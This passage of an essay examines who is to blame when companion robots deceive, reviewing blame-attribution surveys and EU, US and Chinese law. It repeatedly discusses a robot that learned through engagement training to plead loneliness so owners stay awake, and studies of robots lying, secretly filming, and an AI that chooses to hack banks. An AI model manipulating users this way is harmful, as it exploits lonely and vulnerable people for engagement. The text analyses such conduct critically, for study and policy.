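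When the manager was in her office, 92 per cent of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another version, she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. In that version, 75 per cent said that the human had lied and 64 per cent said that the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every group, about three-quarters or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human on a seven-point scale.

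These answers suggest that most people don't find the idea of a lying robot absurd. But Kneer had told them what the robot knew and thought, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether a robot can know or think anything. A robot that learned to say "I'll be lonely if you go" may have no belief about loneliness, and people might be less willing to call its remark a lie if they knew this.

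Kneer also asked participants to rate only Ken, not the manager or the robot's maker. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) describes experiments in which people judged both an owner and the owner's property, which was capable of acting. They never blamed the property more than the owner. The paper warns that people who are asked about only one of the two may blame it more, because they want to blame someone and have no other candidate. An owner alone with her robot at bedtime is in a similar position, since only the robot is there to blame.

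### Three robots and the people behind them

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 participants one of three stories about a robot, based on Danaher's three kinds of deception, and asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. In the external state story, a care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon. In the hidden state story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the superficial state story, a robot in a home goods store helps a worker carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow. The worker tells it to stop and asks a colleague to take over.

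| Robot's behaviour | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to +100) | Called it deceptive | Said nobody else deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the husband | 62.4 | +22.7 | 93 of 169 | 132 of 169 |
| Films secretly | 78.3 | −74.6 | 117 of 161 | 32 of 161 |
| Pretends to get sore | 60.4 | −39.3 | 92 of 166 | 123 of 166 |

Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the pretended soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence. Many justified the lie as a way to protect Maria. The most common defence of the robot that pretended to be sore was that it was trying to bond with its colleagues, and a company might defend the goodnight line in the same way.

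Secret filming was the only deception in this study for which people usually blamed third parties, although *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* makes that claim more generally. Even for the filming, 111 people named the property's owner or manager, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. For the lie to Maria, 36 people named a programmer or developer.

The story about the sore robot is closest to the goodnight line. Of its 166 readers, 21 named the programmer or creator and 17 named Anita or other workers, the people being misled. Only one named the research group, although readers were told that this group had brought the robot into the store and that the robot's topics of conversation gave it the best chance of forming strong bonds. People may find it easier to see who is behind a deception when someone obviously gains from it, as the owner of a rental might gain from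 filming guests. If so, they may overlook a robot company that profits from longer conversations unless someone tells them about its objective.

The answers do not show how much participants blamed the robot compared with its makers, because Rosero and colleagues asked who else had engaged in deceptive behaviour. Someone could think a programmer careless without thinking she had deceived anyone, which would be a reasonable view of the developer in version B. In the story about the sore robot, 46 people mentioned its programming or said that a robot can't deceive. Most of those who believed it was programmed still named no other deceiver.

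The stories differ in how the deception affects people, as well as in the kind of deception. Secret filming invades someone's privacy, while the lie to Maria spares her pain. Participants might have judged hidden state deception less harshly if the robot had concealed something trivial, such as the ability to play chess.

### Choosing the means and choosing the goal

Experiments on autonomy test whether people distinguish a robot that chooses only how to reach a goal from one that also chooses the goal. Earlier research cited in *Who is responsible?* (2025) found that people blamed a robot almost as much as the human involved when it was presented as autonomous, and about as much as the surrounding circumstances when it was not.

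Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, separated autonomy over means from autonomy over goals in a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. About 160 people from Britain and the United States read one of three versions and rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. The ratings were almost the same, at 49 and 73, when the AI also set the goal itself, to gain more influence over society.

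People blamed the AI more when it chose the means, but no more than that when it also chose the goal. Whether robots have goals of their own, which philosophers debate, may therefore make little difference to how much people blame them. If people judge companion robots the same way, they will blame the robot in version B about as much as the imaginary robot in version C.

The user asks for a crime only in the first version, so some of the fall in his blame, from 87 to 50, must be due to his more innocent request rather than to the AI's greater freedom. Comparing the second and third versions is fairer, since he does nothing obviously wrong in either.

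Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. Kneer's participants, by contrast, blamed the robot and the human equally. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) describes the evidence on this question as mixed and strongly dependent on context, so neither result necessarily holds for companion robots.

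### Adding the developer

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. People then blamed the user less, especially when he had asked only for money, but their judgements of the AI hardly changed. They also saw the developer as an important cause of the harm. This counts against the fear that people who blame a machine won't also blame the company that made it, at least when they know what the company did.

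In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not run those tests. People judged the two developers about equally harshly. A robot company might therefore gain little public sympathy by saying that it never read its robot's replies. But the user also behaved differently in the two versions, so it is hard to know how much the testing mattered.

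People gave the developer that ignored its test results the highest rating for foreseeing the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may have meant only that it could foresee attacks on banks in general, not this particular hack. If so, people were judging foreseeability by the kind of harm.

Another experiment left out the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the average blame he received fell from 50 to 28, though he had done the same thing. Participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame, so the rating method did not force them to blame him less. Companion robots often combine one firm's language model with another firm's body and software. It is unknown whether describing the robots as separate parts would also reduce blame for the companies.

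### Learned and hand-programmed deception

None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning. Kneer's robot makes its own decisions, and Carro and Lagnado's AI chooses its own means, but neither study compares learned behaviour with the same behaviour programmed by hand.

Franklin and colleagues argued that people are willing to hold an unpredictable robot responsible, so people might blame a robot more for a line it had learned. But they might also blame the developer more for selling a robot whose behaviour nobody had checked.

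A direct test could use the goodnight line. Every participant would read about the same owner losing half an hour of sleep. Half would learn that a designer wrote the line, and half that it emerged when the company trained the robot to prolong conversations. Within each half, some would read that the company knew about the line before selling the robot, and others that it did not. This second comparison would help show whether people excuse the developer because the line was learned or because they assume the company did not know about it. Participants would then rate separately how much they blame the robot, the developer and the deployer.

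### Whether a lifelike robot protects its maker

Danaher warned that companies might design robots to attract blame that the companies deserve. Joo tested a similar idea with software in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024). In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some of them read a version that named the AI Tony and described it as a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions. Participants then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the team managing it, the programmer, the company and the government.

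Giving the AI a personality raised its average share of the blame from 5.8 to 10.2 per cent and reduced the company's from 29.5 to 23.2 per cent. These results are fragile because Joo used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction. Both results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither would have passed it in a two-tailed test.

The method also meant that any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party separately from 1 to 7. When the AI was described as humanlike, its rating rose from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating also rose slightly, from 5.6 to 6.0, though this could have been chance.

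A humanlike description therefore seems to draw some blame to a machine, but the evidence that it takes blame away from the company is weak. Dividing a fixed total of blame may still resemble some real situations, such as when an owner has the energy for only one complaint and must choose between scolding her robot and writing to its manufacturer. A robot's face and voice might also have a stronger effect than a paragraph about playing the guitar.

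### What a short story leaves out

Most of these participants judged events that had not happened to them, and they knew things that a real owner may not. Rosero and colleagues told them that the robot in the store could not have feelings and that the cleaning robot was filming. Someone living with such a robot would have to discover this before blaming anyone for the deception.

People may also react differently to a robot in person than on video. A team including de Kort and IJsselsteijn (2021) studied reactions to a robot that admitted wrongdoing. Two online studies using videos found signs that people might punish the robot, but in the laboratory people were unwilling to blame or punish it. The students in Kahn and colleagues' study did hold a robot they had met accountable, perhaps because it had just cost them $20.

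Even those students knew Robovie for only 15 minutes. An owner who has talked to her robot every evening for a year might forgive it more readily than a stranger would, or feel more betrayed. Settling this would require a study that follows owners over time and includes people with dementia and others whom online surveys rarely reach.

### Blame and desert

Better studies of this kind could help predict whom customers will complain about and whether an apologetic robot will protect its maker. They could also test philosophers' factual claims, such as Danaher's claim that people will want to punish someone when a robot does harm.

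These surveys cannot establish who deserves the blame. People blamed the user in Carro and Lagnado's story much less when his AI was described as two parts, although this did not make him a better person. Kneer's participants blamed Ken less when his statement happened to be true, although he had tried just as hard to mislead the guest. Some philosophers think that luck affects how much blame people deserve, but they need to support this with an argument rather than a survey.

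Popular judgement matters more if responsibility is a flexible practice, as Tigard holds. But participants can criticise the practice and change their minds. Someone who blamed only the robot for the goodnight line might reconsider after learning that its maker had rewarded it for every extra minute the user stayed.

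## How the law assigns responsibility for deceptive robots

An owner who blames her robot for the goodnight line can sue only a person or an organisation, not the robot itself. What she has to prove depends on the kind of liability. Under fault-based liability, she has to show that someone acted wrongly, usually by being careless. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to show fault, but she still has to prove other things, such as that a product was defective and injured her. A regulator may also be able to fine the company, even if no one sues.

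### A ban that covers unintended manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some AI systems that manipulate or deceive people. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques, which people do not consciously notice, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

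The European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude cases like version B, in which nobody intended the robot to plead. In its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the Commission takes the word to include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. A system might learn manipulation from training data that contain many examples of it, or because manipulation wins good ratings from the people whose feedback trains the system. It might also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance, which is how the robot in version B learned its plea.

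This interpretation could still fail in court. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could argue that a technique with no human purpose behind it isn't purposeful. It could add that the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines. The Commission's best reply is that the words "or the effect" would have little use if someone always had to intend the manipulation, though they would still cover a designer who deliberately makes people feel guilty without meaning to change any important decision.

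The Act defines an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives", and the European Commission says that the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the developer, the deployer or the system itself. The ban binds developers and deployers, each within their own responsibilities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so they must answer for the distortion whichever of the three has the objective. Since the effect is enough for the ban to apply, an authority could apply it to version B without deciding whether the robot has goals.

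The robot in version A may fall outside the Act. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A robot that plays a recording when it hears "goodnight" does little more than follow such a rule. However, the part that recognises the word probably relies on machine learning, so an authority might treat the whole robot as an AI system. In that case, the designer's wish to keep people in the room could count as the objective.

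For both versions, the hardest condition to meet is significant harm. Half an hour of lost sleep is too little. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. It does not expect the ban to cover a companion that is merely humanlike and engaging. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. A company therefore runs a greater risk of breaking the law if its robot pleads every night with thousands of isolated people than if it keeps one person up once.

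Article 5(1)(b) gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Authorities do not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a robot that forces older people into activities and seriously worsens their mental health. Loneliness alone does not count as a vulnerability under this article, because anyone can experience it, though Article 5(1)(a) may still cover a company that exploits it.

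The Act bans some effects that nobody intended, but the Commission considers whether a developer or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable precautions. Merely incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the developer has taken such precautions. This is close to Sharkey and Sharkey's test. A developer who rewarded long conversations and never checked for pleas would probably fail it. The company whose robot learned to hum like its owner's late husband might pass, because the Commission accepts that developers cannot foresee harm from unknown events in a user's personal life.

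The guidelines are also relevant to the care robot that promised medication reminders it could not set. According to the European Commission, false information that a generative system produces by accident might not count as deception if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards. But this applies only if the system is neither intended nor used for a sensitive purpose such as health. A company selling a care app could not easily meet that condition.

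The law allows companies to experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory before releasing a product. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so it would not protect a company that let a curious robot experiment on care-home residents.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The owner can complain to the authorities, but the fine does not compensate her. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum later noted that no enforcement actions under the Act had yet emerged.

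### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, is less demanding. Developers of systems that interact with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Anyone who professionally deploys a system that recognises emotions must tell the people it observes that it is in use. Neither duty depends on an intention to deceive or on any harm.

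These duties do little about the goodnight line. A plastic robot on a bedside table is so obviously a machine that its developer may not have to disclose this. Even if the robot did say it was a machine, it could still claim to be lonely, because the general duty doesn't cover claims about feelings.

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that information is enough for people to choose freely about social robots. They point to evidence that people react more strongly to a robot in the same room than to one on a screen, and suspect that even well-informed people find these reactions hard to resist. In one experiment they cite, people helped a robot for nearly 30 per cent longer when it used a script suited to their cultural background. In another, a robot persuaded people to reveal intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. These experiments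 suggest that people can respond socially to a robot even when they know it is one, but do not test how well disclosure works.

The European Commission regards disclosure as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but says that a technique may still fall under the ban if people know about it and cannot resist it. This matters because De Freitas and colleagues' results suggest that a plea can work on someone who does not believe it.

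### Compensation for a defective robot

In the European Union, a robot's owner can seek compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

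A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a company that builds a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour is still responsible for any harm this causes. Matthias thought that such unpredictability could make it unjust to blame the maker. The European Union has instead adopted something close to Sætra's view, at least for compensation.

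Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, including machine-learning algorithms. They keep control for as long as they can supply updates. A company that can still update a robot therefore could not use this defence for a plea the robot learned to make after the sale.

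Continued learning could bring an older robot under the new rules. If learning substantially modifies a product, the European Union treats the product as newly supplied when the change occurs. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a hazard. A robot sold in November 2026 might qualify if it learned to plead the following spring, but a court would have to decide whether the new behavior was a large enough change.

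The directive covers only some kinds of harm. Psychological damage must be medically recognised, and the preamble describes it as affecting the victim's general health and possibly requiring treatment. The owner cannot claim for losing half an hour of sleep, but she might have a claim if the robot's pleas led her to abandon her friends and she developed depression. Financial loss or an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself, so she could not use the directive just to recover her subscription fees or to get compensation because the robot secretly filmed her.

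It is also uncertain whether a robot can be defective because of something it says. Information is not a product under the directive, so the company might compare the goodnight line to a distressing passage in an e-book. The owner could answer that her complaint is about the software that chose the line and kept repeating it. Her argument is stronger in version B, where the software selected the plea for its effect, than in version A, where it played a fixed recording. But courts must consider the robot's design, and a recording installed in a robot for vulnerable people is still part of that design.

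The owner must prove her injury, the defect and the connection between them. This could be difficult if the evidence is in training records that only the company holds. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its connection to her injury, is likely. The European Union lists machine learning among the sources of such complexity, so her case may be easier to prove if the robot learned its behaviour.

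The company has another defence if it can show that nobody could have discovered the defect while the robot was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. This defence would be weak in version B because research has already been published on chatbots that learn manipulation and plead with departing users. It would be more promising for the hum. Member states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if this serves the public interest.

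When a defective component makes the robot defective, the component's supplier and the robot's manufacturer are both liable, and the owner can claim full compensation from either. The supplier could be the firm that provided the language model. Dividing a robot's production between two companies therefore does not reduce the compensation its owner can claim, although people in Carro and Lagnado's experiment blamed the user less when an AI system had two parts.

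A care home that puts the robot beside a resident's bed is not usually a manufacturer, so a claim against it would depend on national law, such as the law of negligence, which requires the resident to show carelessness. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A resident who can prove that staff ignored complaints about the robot must therefore still establish the causal link under national rules.

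### Why consumer law does not require intent

Consumer law may cover less serious harms. Under a 1983 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, because the aim is to protect people's choices, which an honest mistake can distort as much as a lie can. If a company sells to a particular group, such as older people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

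On this test, versions A and B are equally deceptive if they leave the same impression. It is harder to tell whether a robot's claim to be lonely affects a consumer's choices about the product, though it clearly might if the robot says this when she tries to cancel her subscription. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. These could include a plea that pressures an owner who knows the robot feels nothing.

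European consumer law works similarly. As the European Commission explains, authorities need only show that a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase or service that she would not otherwise have made. Even accurate information can be misleading if the company presents it in a way that distorts her decision. Consumer law does not require significant harm, so it could apply to a plea that is too minor for the AI Act.

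### Rules for companions

Some governments have written rules specifically for artificial companions. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not communicating with a human, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure, a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and stronger safeguards for users the operator knows to be minors. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

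Neither law expressly excludes robots. California exempts some voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A companion robot or a talking toy that remembers a child would probably not qualify. However, California's definition covers only systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses, so the robot in version A might fall outside it. Both laws require disclosure, but neither generally forbids a companion from pleading with an adult who wants to leave.

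Courts have so far dealt mainly with apps. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective. An owner suing over a robot could more easily show that it was a product, but she might still have to base her claim on its design rather than on what it said.

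In 2025, the FTC also acted against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, alleging that it had let another company collect children's locations through the toys' app without parents' consent. That case was about privacy, and a child's belief that a toy loved her would raise different issues.

China's rules on humanlike interaction services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 came closer to addressing the goodnight line than either American state law. It barred providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, and required companions to let users leave easily. The company in version B could deny violating the first provision, because it concerned human aims. The second concerned what the service did when someone tried to leave, whether a person had written that behaviour or training had produced it. The draft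 covered emotional interaction through speech as well as text, which fits a talking robot.

### Companies that point to the machine

Companies are unlikely to avoid these duties by claiming that their machines are independent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case decided in British Columbia in February 2024, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling, but according to the page it linked to on the airline's website, he could not.

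Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

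Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Air Canada's carelessness was enough, and Rivers did not ask whether the chatbot or anyone at the airline wanted to deceive. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and a false statement about fares is easier to prove and to value in damages than a robot's false claim to be lonely. But a robot company would have the same difficulty presenting its product as an independent speaker.

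In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study whether the law could eventually recognize such independence by making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they caused. A robot would not need a mind to qualify, since companies are already legal persons. Its maker would probably have to provide the money to pay for the damage, perhaps through an insurance fund.

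More than 150 experts objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018, partly because they thought the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. Legal personality could also let a company give each robot a small fund and leave victims to claim against the fund instead of the company. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the company liable as well, but then the robot's legal status would add little that compulsory insurance could not provide. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

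### What a judgment leaves open

Strict liability determines who pays for an injury without determining who behaved badly. If the hum caused the widow a recognised psychological illness and the manufacturer could not prove that the defect had been undiscoverable, the manufacturer might owe her compensation even if none of its engineers had been careless. The payment could be a reasonable cost of selling a machine that learns, since the company can spread it among its customers.

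A company that deserves blame can also escape legal consequences. Suppose its managers know that the robot's plea works because owners believe it, and keep it for that reason. They are deliberately deceiving their customers. But if each owner loses only a little sleep, nobody has an injury that the product liability directive covers, and the harm may be too small for the AI Act. Consumer law might apply, but a regulator would have to take up the case.

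Negligence cases reveal more about blame because the court has to examine what the defendant should have done. But the court's finding may be about the company as a whole. If an engineer warned that the robot pleaded with lonely people and an executive released it anyway, an order for the company to pay damages would not by itself show how much each was to blame.
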